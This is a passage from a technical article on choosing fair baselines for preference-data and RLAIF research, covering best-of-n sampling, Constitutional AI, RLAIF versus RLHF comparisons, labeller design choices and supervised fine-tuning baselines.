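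The result depends heavily on the scoring program and the model. The share was 56% with a program that also looks for answer letters in ordinary text. Only one larger pair had gains to analyse, a 32B base model and a version trained with a different recipe. Its share was about 2%, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

The 82% also covers only multiple-choice questions on subjects other than the one used in training. On MATH-500 and another set of maths problems, both the base and trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's program could read, so missing boxes are unlikely to be the main reason for the low MATH-500 scores in the two papers above. Lyu didn't reproduce any paper's published evaluation, so his percentages aren't corrections to published gains.

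The same problem affects preference-data papers that report scores on maths or multiple-choice benchmarks. When a judge compares open-ended responses, there is no boxed answer to extract, but the judge may still penalise the base model for a missing ending, a stray heading or an unprompted second question.

The size of the effect in preference-data papers is unknown, but Lyu's method could be used to estimate it with little extra work. Researchers can store the base model's outputs, cut each one where the model starts a new question, and judge them again. If the base model's win rate rises sharply, the original comparison partly measured whether the model stopped after answering. Publishing the outputs, as Chandak and colleagues recommend, would let others run the same check.

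### Best-of-n with a reward model

A good prompt tells the base model what kind of response to write without using the new preference data. Best-of-n sampling uses the data if the researcher trains its reward model on the new pairs. If policy training started from an SFT model, the best-of-n samples should come from that model rather than the base model.

The best-of-16 baseline helps distinguish problems with the data from problems with policy training. If best-of-16 clearly beats a single random sample and the trained policy doesn't, the pairs contain useful information that policy training failed to exploit. If best-of-16 matches the trained policy, the main benefit of training is that users get the same quality from one sample instead of 16, which can save a lot of compute.

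Researchers can also use best-of-n to compare two preference datasets with little compute, by training a reward model on each and using both models to select from the same 16 responses. However, the datasets may rank differently when used to train policies. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, DeltaQwen produced the best policies but poor reward models.

Picking the best of n responses shifts the distribution of outputs, just as training does, and a simple formula gives the size of the shift. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the checkpoint scores lower than response $y$. For best-of-n to return $y$, one of the n draws must be $y$ and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Selection therefore multiplies the checkpoint's probability for $y$ by $n F(y)^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n keeps:

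$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F(y)] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $F$ for a random response is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, $F$ is the largest of n such values, and the average of its logarithm is $-1/n$.

For n = 16, the divergence is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84. For the 1,024 samples that AlpacaFarm used, it is about 5.93, so sampling 64 times as many responses adds only about 4.1.

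The formula assumes that the draws are independent, that they come from the reference model with the same prompt and temperature, and that no two responses tie. When ties or duplicates occur, the true divergence is lower than the formula gives. A model that always gives the same response would have a divergence of zero for any n.

The divergence of 1.84 for best-of-16 is measured over a whole response, while some training software reports the average per token. For a 200-token response, 1.84 is less than 0.01 per token. Once the units match, a researcher can compare the trained policy with best-of-n at a similar divergence. A policy that needs a divergence of 20 to equal best-of-16 has changed the model's behaviour far more for the same quality.

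Selection works only if the checkpoint sometimes produces a good response. If 5% of its responses to a prompt are good, 16 samples have a 56% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are good, the chance is 1.6%, and training may be the only practical way to make good responses common.

Good responses are seldom that rare on popular maths benchmarks. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) reports that existing base models solve nearly all the problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 at least once in 1,024 attempts. This is an upper bound on best-of-n accuracy, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, whereas best-of-n also needs the reward model to pick a correct attempt.

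### Base models that may already follow instructions

All these comparisons treat the base model as one that hasn't yet learned to be an assistant. Lin and colleagues state that their three base models had no instruction or preference tuning. This is less clear for some newer models, because a developer can mix questions and answers into late pretraining and still call the result a base model.

The Qwen2.5 models show signs of this. The 32B base model in Lyu's study followed a request for a boxed answer almost every time, with no examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also comes with a chat template whose default message makes such a request, though the template alone proves little, since a developer might include it to help people who fine-tune the model.

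Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in about 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on the rest. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised its overall score by 15 points. A model trained only on ordinary web pages would be unlikely to answer math problems with code it couldn't run.

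Some base models may also have been trained on the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that most reports of large gains from random or incorrect rewards involve Qwen2.5 models and a few public maths benchmarks. They attribute such unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included benchmark problems.

Instruction data in pretraining can make a gain look too small, because the base model already answers questions properly and has less room to improve. It can also make a gain look too large, because training may only bring out a habit the model already had, in which case even poor data would produce a gain. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards for incorrect answers produced large gains on Qwen models and almost none on Llama and OLMo models.

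For this reason, Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test new training methods on several model families. It helps if at least one, like OLMo, has public training data that others can search for instructions and test questions. Comparing two preference datasets is safer than comparing against the base model if both policies start from the same checkpoint, because they then share any head start. The checkpoint may still favour the dataset that more closely resembles the instructions it was trained on.

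## Comparing against reinforcement learning from AI feedback

The cheapest alternative to a new labelling method is often to ask a capable language model which of two responses is better. An RLAIF baseline tests whether the new method improves on this, which a comparison with the base model doesn't show. The researcher has an ordinary AI labeller label the same pairs, trains a second policy on its labels with the same settings, and compares the two policies.

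"RLAIF" is difficult to use as a baseline because the term covers many procedures. For the sourdough question, one researcher might ask a small model "Which response is better, 1 or 2?" and record the answer. Another might give a large model a page of rating instructions, have it reason about both responses, ask again with the responses swapped, and average the two results. Both would call their baseline RLAIF, but a new method could easily beat the first and lose to the second.

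### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts that people or a model had written to provoke harmful responses. The assistant then criticised each of its answers according to a written principle and rewrote it. SFT on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones produced the starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning.

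That checkpoint generated two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate model chose between them according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. The original RLAIF then trained its reward model on both AI and human feedback, using 182,831 of these AI labels and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

Before training on AI labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether language models could label well. They tested the models on 438 comparisons that they had written and ranked themselves. About half were new, harder cases, added because models already got well over 90% of the older ones right. Accuracy rose with model size. Letting the larger models reason before choosing a response helped considerably, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues expected still larger ones to rival reward models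 trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

They also found that the form of the label mattered. Unlike a binary label, a soft label records the labeller's probability $p$ that response A is better. If $d$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss on a soft label is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $d = \log(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 0.6 asks for a gap of about 0.4, and a probability of 0.99 asks for a gap of 4.6. With a binary label there is no gap at which the loss stops falling.

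Soft labels gave much better results than binary ones when the labeller answered directly. When it reasoned first, it had usually chosen an answer before giving its verdict, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60% because the policies otherwise learned to give more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on human labels, but the two groups of policies differed in more than the source of their labels. The AI-feedback policies started from the model trained on rewritten answers, while the human-feedback policies started from a pretrained model. The human labels also came from an earlier period, when the instructions probably led workers to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Workers in the new evaluation had instructions to prefer the less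 evasive of two equally harmless responses, which put the human-feedback policies at a disadvantage.

### What makes an AI labeller strong or weak

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google later tested many of these choices separately in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 models label 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. They then counted how often the labels matched human ones. The table combines their results with those of Bai and colleagues.

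| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the labeller | On summaries, the large, small and extra-small models matched human labels 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time (Lee and colleagues) |
| Short or detailed instructions | Detailed instructions raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4% and made under a point of difference on the other tasks (Lee and colleagues) |
| Examples in the prompt | Two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% but lowered it on helpfulness; eight lowered it on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8% (Lee and colleagues) |
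| Reasoning before the verdict | With short instructions, it added 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task (Lee and colleagues) |
| Averaging several samples of reasoning | It helped slightly with five samples (Bai and colleagues); with 16 samples it lowered agreement by 1.8 to 5.2 points, depending on temperature (Lee and colleagues) |
| One order or both | After a swap, the large model chose the same position 18% of the time and the extra-small model 56% (Lee and colleagues) |
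| One principle or many | Drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one (Bai and colleagues) |
| Soft or binary labels | Soft labels were much better when the labeller didn't reason first (Bai and colleagues) |
| Reward model or direct scoring | People preferred summaries from a policy trained with direct scores 60% of the time (Lee and colleagues) |

The size of the labeller affected agreement most. Moving from the extra-small model to the large one raised agreement by 15 points, while the best prompt beat the plainest by less than three. The best prompt changed with the task. Lee and colleagues got the highest agreement on summaries with detailed instructions and reasoning, on helpfulness with short instructions and reasoning, and on harmlessness with short instructions and two examples. A researcher who copies one of these prompts to another task may get a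 weaker baseline without noticing.

Averaging over both orders deals with position bias. Suppose a labeller gives response A a probability of 80% when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The average is 60%, a mild preference for A. If the labeller instead gives 90% to whichever response comes first, using only one order would produce a confident label based only on position. Averaging both orders gives 50%, so the pair doesn't train the reward model to prefer either response.

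### Replacing human labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on human and AI labels for the same prompts and responses, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used about 92,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI and more than 40,000 training pairs from each of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue datasets. PaLM 2's large model provided the AI labels. All the policies and reward models were versions of PaLM 2's extra-small model, and they trained each policy with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

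For summaries, the reward model for AI labels started from the SFT model, and the one for human labels started from the pretrained model. Each checkpoint was the one that gave better agreement with held-out human labels, but the alternative was only about a point worse, so using different checkpoints probably didn't matter much.

Human raters ranked the summaries and helpful replies without ties. For the harmlessness task, they rated each reply separately because many replies were equally safe. The first two groups of rows below give win rates, and the last gives the share of replies that raters considered harmless.

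| Task and comparison | As judged | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful replies: RLAIF over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: RLHF over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: RLAIF over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
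| Harmless replies: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

Lee and colleagues corrected for length because both kinds of feedback made summaries longer. SFT summaries averaged 132 characters, RLHF summaries 161 and RLAIF summaries 164. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length, a method they describe as imperfect. On summaries, the correction removes more than half of the lead that RLAIF and RLHF each have over SFT, but it has little effect on the comparison between the two.

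The team tried a fourth dataset, the Reddit-based SHP, but neither RLAIF nor RLHF clearly improved on SFT after correcting for length. RLAIF was "comparable to RLHF" on this dataset only in that sense. Matching RLHF is meaningful only when training on human labels produces a real gain over the starting checkpoint.

### Smaller labellers and direct scoring

In the main experiment, the labeller was much larger than the policy, so some of the gain might have come from training a weaker model on a stronger model's labels. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with an extra-small labeller, the same size as the policy. People preferred the new policy to SFT 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller. After the length correction, both figures were 59%. This is surprising, given that the small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7%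 of pairs. However, one result on summaries doesn't show that small labellers are generally good enough.

Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, in which the labeller scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. This method needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model. The labeller assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is based on the average:

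$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the AI labeler assigns a probability of 30% to a score of 7, 50% to 8 and 20% to 9, the weighted average is 7.9, which the training program then rescales to lie between −1 and 1.

With an extra-small labeller, direct RLAIF beat SFT 74% of the time on summaries (65% after the length correction) and 66% on helpful replies. In the helpfulness experiment, the labeller was the same checkpoint the policy started from, so no larger model was involved. Direct RLAIF may have done well partly because the labeller's scores, unlike a reward model's, don't depend on training data from the starting checkpoint.

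Direct RLAIF uses no preference pairs, so it is a useful baseline for testing claims that a set of pairs is valuable. However, it calls the labeller for every response during training, and a fair comparison should count those calls.

### What "comparable to RLHF" depends on

Human labels are the natural baseline for a claim that AI labels can replace them, but their quality varies. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, Lee and colleagues' reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human labels 72.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% on summaries. RLAIF's 12-point advantage in harmlessness may therefore be partly due to noisy human labels. People with clearer instructions might have provided a much stronger baseline. A paper that uses human labels should state who labelled the data, what instructions they had and how often they agreed.

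The result also varies with the task and setup. In AlpacaFarm, human labels produced a better policy than labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Lee and colleagues found no such gap on summaries or helpful replies.

Where the human evaluation showed no gap, it may have been too small to detect one. It used about 2,000 prompts across several comparisons, with three raters per prompt. If one comparison used 500 prompts, and each prompt is counted once, the 95% margin of error around a 50% win rate is about 4 points either way. With all 2,000 prompts, it would be about 2 points. The results rule out a large disadvantage for AI labels on these tasks, but not a small one.

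Another experiment in the same paper suggests how noisy these win rates are. A summarization policy trained with the same labelling prompt as the main RLAIF policy beat SFT 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the main policy. That four-point difference is twice the gap between RLAIF and RLHF in the main experiment.

### Newer comparisons and mixed labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) obtained a less favourable result for AI labels in *RLTHF*. They trained policies with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, and varied how they labelled the preference pairs. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each policy's responses with those of the SFT model.

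| Labels | Win rate over SFT, dialogue | Win rate over SFT, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's labels came within a point of human labels on summaries but produced no gain over SFT on dialogue. Lee and colleagues had found AI and human labels about equally good on the helpful part of the same dialogue collection. The two teams used different labellers, policies, training algorithms and judges, so it is unclear why their dialogue results differ. The labelling prompt is one possible cause. Xu and colleagues chose not to tune theirs closely, since a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not be able to see all the data. Their RLAIF baseline may be realistic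 for that setting but weaker than it could have been.

Their targeted method first trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then ranks the training pairs by how strongly the model's scores support each label. Pairs near the bottom are likely to be mislabeled, so the method automatically flips the lowest-ranked labels and sends the next group of pairs to people. After several rounds of correction and retraining, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. The row with human labels on randomly chosen pairs is a good control because it uses the same number of human labels, and it shows that choosing which pairs to send to people matters a lot.

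The targeted method also beat human labels alone. Xu and colleagues think this is because it filters out noisy pairs. Filtering alone isn't enough, since five rounds without human labels left the reward model's accuracy almost unchanged. But an all-human dataset filtered the same way would be a better baseline for the claim that a little targeted human labelling beats a lot of ordinary human labelling.

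The two teams' human labels may not be equally noisy. Xu and colleagues' final reward model for dialogue agreed with the human labels in their test set 91.8% of the time, whereas Lee and colleagues' reward models trained on human labels reached only 72% to 76% on Anthropic's data. A stronger reward model might explain part of this gap, but the gap is very large, so a result against one team's human baseline may not hold against the other's.

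Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on both human and AI labels. The resulting policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that a different mixture, such as far more AI labels than human ones, might work better.

However, more AI labels can't remove the labeller's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI labeller as biased if its probability of preferring one response differs from the human probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but the labeller prefers it only 30% of the time. A million AI labels would give a very precise estimate of 30%. We need some human labels to discover the gap, so the paper pairs a small human-labelled set with a larger AI-labelled one.

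Lambert writes that researchers haven't fully established where AI feedback does better than human data, and that no study has examined the best balance between them across a broad range of tasks. He notes that NVIDIA has used both human preferences and AI feedback for its Nemotron models.

A competent RLAIF baseline in 2026 should at least use a strong recent labeller, give it instructions written for the task, and show it each pair of responses in both orders. It should also use soft labels if the labeller provides probabilities, and test whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Cost is seldom a good reason to omit these steps, since labelling 60,000 pairs in both orders costs less than $1,200 at Lambert's price of under a cent per label. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Xu and colleagues' results may understate what a current labeller can do, but measuring the difference would require a new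 comparison.

### Changing only the principles

The written principles can also change the strength of an RLAIF baseline. Bell and colleagues trained two versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, using the same procedure but different constitutions of ten principles each. One constitution came from an earlier method that infers principles from preference labels alone. Its principles mostly concerned style and completeness, such as "Directly answers the user's specific request." The new constitution included a principle against giving false or harmful information.

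For each constitution, Bell and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its answers to 2,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, then ran SFT on the results. The SFT model generated two responses to each of 4,000 more prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini chose between them according to a randomly selected principle. That left nearly 4,000 labelled pairs per constitution for DPO.

The two models had almost the same benchmark scores, but their answers to 100 unsafe test prompts were very different. The researchers read the answers and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of those from the model trained on the older method's constitution and in 11% of those from the other model. They found attempts to reduce harm or redirect the user in 37% of the first model's answers and 75% of the second's. If a new method reduced harmful suggestions by 26 points over an RLAIF baseline using the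 style-focused principles, better principles alone might explain the whole gain.

A principle about answering directly could plausibly favour the wrong response to an unsafe request. But the principles also guided the rewriting before SFT, and Bell and colleagues report no results for models trained with SFT alone, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the preference labels. They also trained only one model per constitution, so repeating the experiment with new random seeds would be worthwhile.

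The order of the responses in the labelling prompt is worth changing in any reimplementation. The published template puts the response sampled at temperature 0.6 first and the one sampled at 0.9 second, and the description does not include a repeat with the order reversed. A labeller biased towards the first position would train the policy towards lower-temperature responses. Both constitutions went through the same process, so this bias is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

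### Re-implementing RLAIF fairly

The following procedure assumes that the new method's claim is about labels. If the method also changes the prompts or responses, the researcher needs to control for those changes too.

1. **Fix everything except the labels.** Both methods should label the same response pairs, and both policies should start from the same checkpoint. Give RLAIF as many attempts at tuning the training settings as the new method gets.

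2. **Choose the labeller to suit the claim.** To test whether a new procedure gets more out of a given model, use that model as the RLAIF labeller. To test whether anyone should adopt the procedure, use the strongest labeller available at a similar cost. The RLCD paper's weak RLAIF baseline at 7B shows why one labeller may not be enough. Whether SFT on the labeller's own answers would do as well needs a separate baseline.

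3. **Collect human labels for a few hundred pairs before training.** Draw the pairs from the same source as the training data, use half to choose the labelling prompt, and report accuracy on the other half. With 400 pairs in the second half and accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so small differences between prompts mean little. Measure how often people agree with each other on these same pairs. Lee and colleagues compared their labeller's 78% on summaries with human agreement of 73% to 77%, but they had tested the labeller only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which probably made it look better.

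4. **Look for faults in the labels.** Accuracy near 50% suggests that the labeller can't do the task or is choosing by position, and accuracy well below 50% suggests that a program has swapped the labels. Report how often the verdict changes when the responses trade places.

5. **Train policies with more than one good variant.** Label accuracy can identify a broken labeller, but it is an unreliable guide to which working labeller will produce the best policy. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts whose labels matched human ones 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. Yet the reward model trained on the second set of labels was less accurate than the first, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Choosing by reward-model accuracy would have given the weaker baseline.

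6. **Report the strongest variant and list the others.** Choose it on validation prompts and evaluate it once on the test prompts, preferably with a judge other than the labeller. If even the best RLAIF policy fails to beat the starting checkpoint, say so.

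## Comparing against supervised fine-tuning

When a large model labels the pairs, the policy may improve because it picks up some of that model's knowledge, which would make the preference method an indirect way of copying a stronger model. A binary label from GPT-4 records only which of two responses it preferred, at most one bit of information, while an answer written by GPT-4 gives the policy several hundred tokens to imitate. SFT on such answers might therefore teach the policy just as much.

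This can't explain every gain from AI feedback, since Lee and colleagues used a labeller no larger than the policy and still beat SFT. But many pipelines use a much larger labeller, and their results should be compared against an SFT baseline.

### Four SFT baselines

"SFT" can refer to at least four different baselines in a preference-data paper.

| Baseline | Further training after the starting checkpoint | Rival explanation it tests |
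|---|---|---|
| SFT starting checkpoint | None | SFT had already produced the improvement |
| SFT on all the prompts | The original teacher's answers to the prompts used for preference training | More prompts and more training would do as well |
| SFT on the preferred responses | The chosen response from each pair | The rejected responses add nothing |
| SFT on the labeller's own answers | The labeller's answers to the same prompts | Imitating the labeller works as well as learning from its labels |

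For the sourdough question, the labeller preferred response A, which gave a feeding schedule. SFT on the preferred responses trains the policy to reproduce A. SFT on the labeller's own answers instead trains the policy to reproduce what the labeller writes when given the question, which may be better than both A and B. The context-distillation baseline in the RLCD paper is closest to SFT on the preferred responses.

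Cost is a poor reason to omit the labeller's own answers. Sharma and colleagues point out that labelling may even cost more than answering, because the labeller has to read the prompt and both responses. With a 100-token prompt and two 300-token responses, the labeller reads 700 tokens per comparison, not counting the labelling instructions, or 1,400 if it compares the responses in both orders. To answer the prompt itself, it reads 100 tokens and writes about 300. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the answer costs as much as 1,600 read tokens, slightly more than comparing the responses in both orders.

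### Labels or answers from the same model

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues compared the two uses of a strong model. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts.

The RLAIF pipeline began with SFT on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. The other 90% were used to build pairs, each with one response from the teacher and one from the new SFT model. GPT-4 or Claude picked the better response, and DPO trained the policy on the labelled pairs. The SFT baselines used a teacher's answers to all the prompts. Using only 10% of the prompts for SFT probably didn't handicap RLAIF much, because Llama 7B improved very little when SFT also used the other 90%.

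They repeated the comparison with Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek models and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval, which measures win rates against Davinci003. In every case, the model that had labelled the training pairs also judged the evaluation, using the same prompt for both. That should have favoured RLAIF, which trains a policy on the preferences that the evaluation measures.

As described earlier, AI feedback usually gave a clear gain over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by training on GPT-4's labels, for every pretrained model tested. SFT on Claude's answers also matched or beat the two-step procedure with Claude's labels.

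Sharma and colleagues then used the same model as teacher and labeller. SFT on a tenth of GPT-4's answers gave a much better starting checkpoint than before, and training that checkpoint on GPT-4's feedback gave little or no improvement over SFT on all of GPT-4's answers. With Claude in both roles on Llama 7B, RLAIF did worse than SFT on all of Claude's answers. They concluded that AI feedback helps mainly when the labeller is stronger than the teacher, and that its gains in open-source models partly make up for weak SFT data.

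Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the UltraChat and UltraFeedback setup, in which GPT-3.5 generated UltraChat's responses and GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels. A gain over the SFT checkpoint in this setup could come from replacing a weak teacher with a strong labeller.

The 2024 experiment may have favoured SFT in two ways. First, a policy trained on GPT-4's answers learns to write like GPT-4, which may rate its own style more highly when it acts as the judge. The Claude experiments have the same problem because Claude was both the source of the answers and the judge. Second, Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but used one learning rate and one value of β, 0.05, for every DPO run, so a wider search might have improved the RLAIF results.

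### Swapping preference data between models

Llama 7B's small gain from GPT-4's labels had two possible causes. Its SFT model might have produced uninformative pairs of responses, or Llama 7B itself might have been bad at learning from preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested this by swapping preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

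| Model whose responses are in the pairs | Win rate of the Llama 7B policy | Win rate of the Mistral 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 71.1% |

Switching to Mistral's pairs raised each policy's win rate by 2.6 points, which is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference if we treat the results as independent. Llama 7B remained more than 23 points behind Mistral 7B with either set of pairs, so poor responses in its own pairs were not the main problem.

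The swap doesn't show that preference data matters little in general. Mistral was already the better model, so the 23-point gap doesn't measure how much more it gained from preferences. If the swapped datasets followed the paper's usual design, both contained GPT-3.5's response to each prompt, so the swap changed only the other response in each pair.

### A bandit example

Sharma and colleagues built a bandit problem to explain how SFT could beat RLAIF. In a bandit problem, a policy makes a single choice and receives a reward. The 100 actions in this one stand for possible responses and are ranked by true reward. A strong teacher mostly chooses actions near the 80th percentile, and a weak student mostly chooses ones near the 40th.

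The SFT policy learns from 500,000 of the teacher's actions, so it ends up close to the teacher. For RLAIF, the student produces 500,000 pairs of actions, and the true reward labels the better action in each pair. A reward model learns from those labels, and the final policy follows the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with β set to 0.1. RLAIF improves the student but leaves it well below the SFT policy.

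A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the reward rises by a constant amount $k$ from one action to the next. Multiplying the bell curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ then moves it without changing its width, and the new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{s^2 k}{\beta}$$

With $\mu = 40$, $s = 10$, $k = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the mean moves up 20 places to 60. The SFT policy, which copies the teacher, is at 80. (These values of $s$ and $k$ are only for illustration, and the formula ignores the limit at 100.)

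The result reverses if the student starts closer to the teacher. A student at 65 would move to 85 and beat SFT. A student with more varied responses would also move further, because the shift grows with $s^2$. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that RLAIF can beat SFT if the student's exploration produces actions above the 80th percentile. RLAIF may also produce less variable choices than SFT, which helps if those choices centre on good actions.

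Lowering β to 0.05 could also reverse the result by moving the student from 40 to 80, but only if the reward model is accurate in a region where it has almost no data. With the numbers above, only about 30 of the student's million sampled actions would rank above 80. Sharma and colleagues warn that a policy trained with a very low β can exploit errors in the learned reward.

The bandit doesn't match the main language-model experiments very well, because both actions in each bandit pair come from the student, while each pair in those experiments included a response from the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and labeller, every pair contained a GPT-4 response, so a lack of good responses can't explain why AI feedback added so little.

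### PPO and human feedback

Sharma and colleagues' main experiments used offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs. PPO samples new responses as the policy improves, so it could find better responses than those in the original pairs. In an appendix to the published version, they tested PPO on Mistral 7B, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the labeller. Their reward model matched GPT-4's labels on 84% of held-out pairs.

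Across five settings, PPO changed the AlpacaEval win rate by −0.9 to 3.4 points from the SFT checkpoint. DPO had raised it by 14.4 points, and SFT on GPT-4's answers did better still. To save memory, the PPO runs updated only small added matrices rather than all the model's weights, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget hurt PPO's results. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned PPO run would compare with SFT.

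They also limit their claim to AI feedback. People who write thousands of demonstrations have little reason to make each one excellent and may not know enough to do so, but they can often recognise a good answer. Human comparisons can therefore contain information that human demonstrations lack. GPT-4 writes a good answer about as easily as it compares two, so its labels have less of an advantage over its answers. SFT on human demonstrations is still a useful baseline for a method that uses human labels, but the 2024 results don't predict which would perform better.

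### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Later work found cases where DPO improves a model but SFT on the preferred responses makes it worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, called the delta, even if neither response is better than what the policy already writes.

In their first experiment, they removed every UltraFeedback response by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on what remained, either with DPO on the pairs or with SFT on the chosen responses. In a second experiment, the chosen responses were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to 50,000 prompts, and the rejected responses came from the 3B model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

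| Starting checkpoint and pairs | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own responses over Llama 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The second row shows why a paper should report the starting checkpoint as well as the SFT baseline. DPO beat SFT by 8.4 points, mostly because SFT scored 7.8 points below the starting checkpoint. DPO beat that checkpoint by only 0.6 points.

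When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in the second experiment, Llama 8B's score fell to 63.2. This control tests whether the direction of the preference matters or whether any DPO training on these responses would help. The two directions differed by only 1.1 points, so it would be good to repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

Geng and colleagues got a much clearer result from a toy experiment. Llama 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two increased it to 81.1. The number fell to 1.1 when they reversed the preference, and hardly changed when both responses had three headings. DPO had taught the model to add headings rather than to write three. This also shows the danger of learning only a direction, since the policy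 ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

#### A full-scale test

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models. Its preference data uses responses from models as large as 72B and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000. They kept the 8B SFT checkpoint and the prompts but replaced every response with one from a small model. In each pair, they assumed the larger model's response was better, as in DeltaQwen.

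| Pairs used to train Tülu 3 8B SFT | Chosen model's own score | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. The best set of weak pairs matched the original data, although no model larger than 3B had written or labelled a response. GPT-4o's labels for the same Qwen pairs agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them produced a policy that scored 62.9. These gains can't be explained by a stronger model passing on its knowledge through the labels.

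However, the small Qwen 2.5 3B model outscored the SFT checkpoint on the MATH benchmark, 63.1 to 31.2, so some of the policy's improvement in maths may have come from imitating better answers. The evidence is clearer on tasks where the model that wrote the chosen answers was worse than the SFT checkpoint. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and the SFT checkpoint scored 76.0, but the policy scored 79.8 after DPO on pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B.

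#### Larger models and the size of the gap

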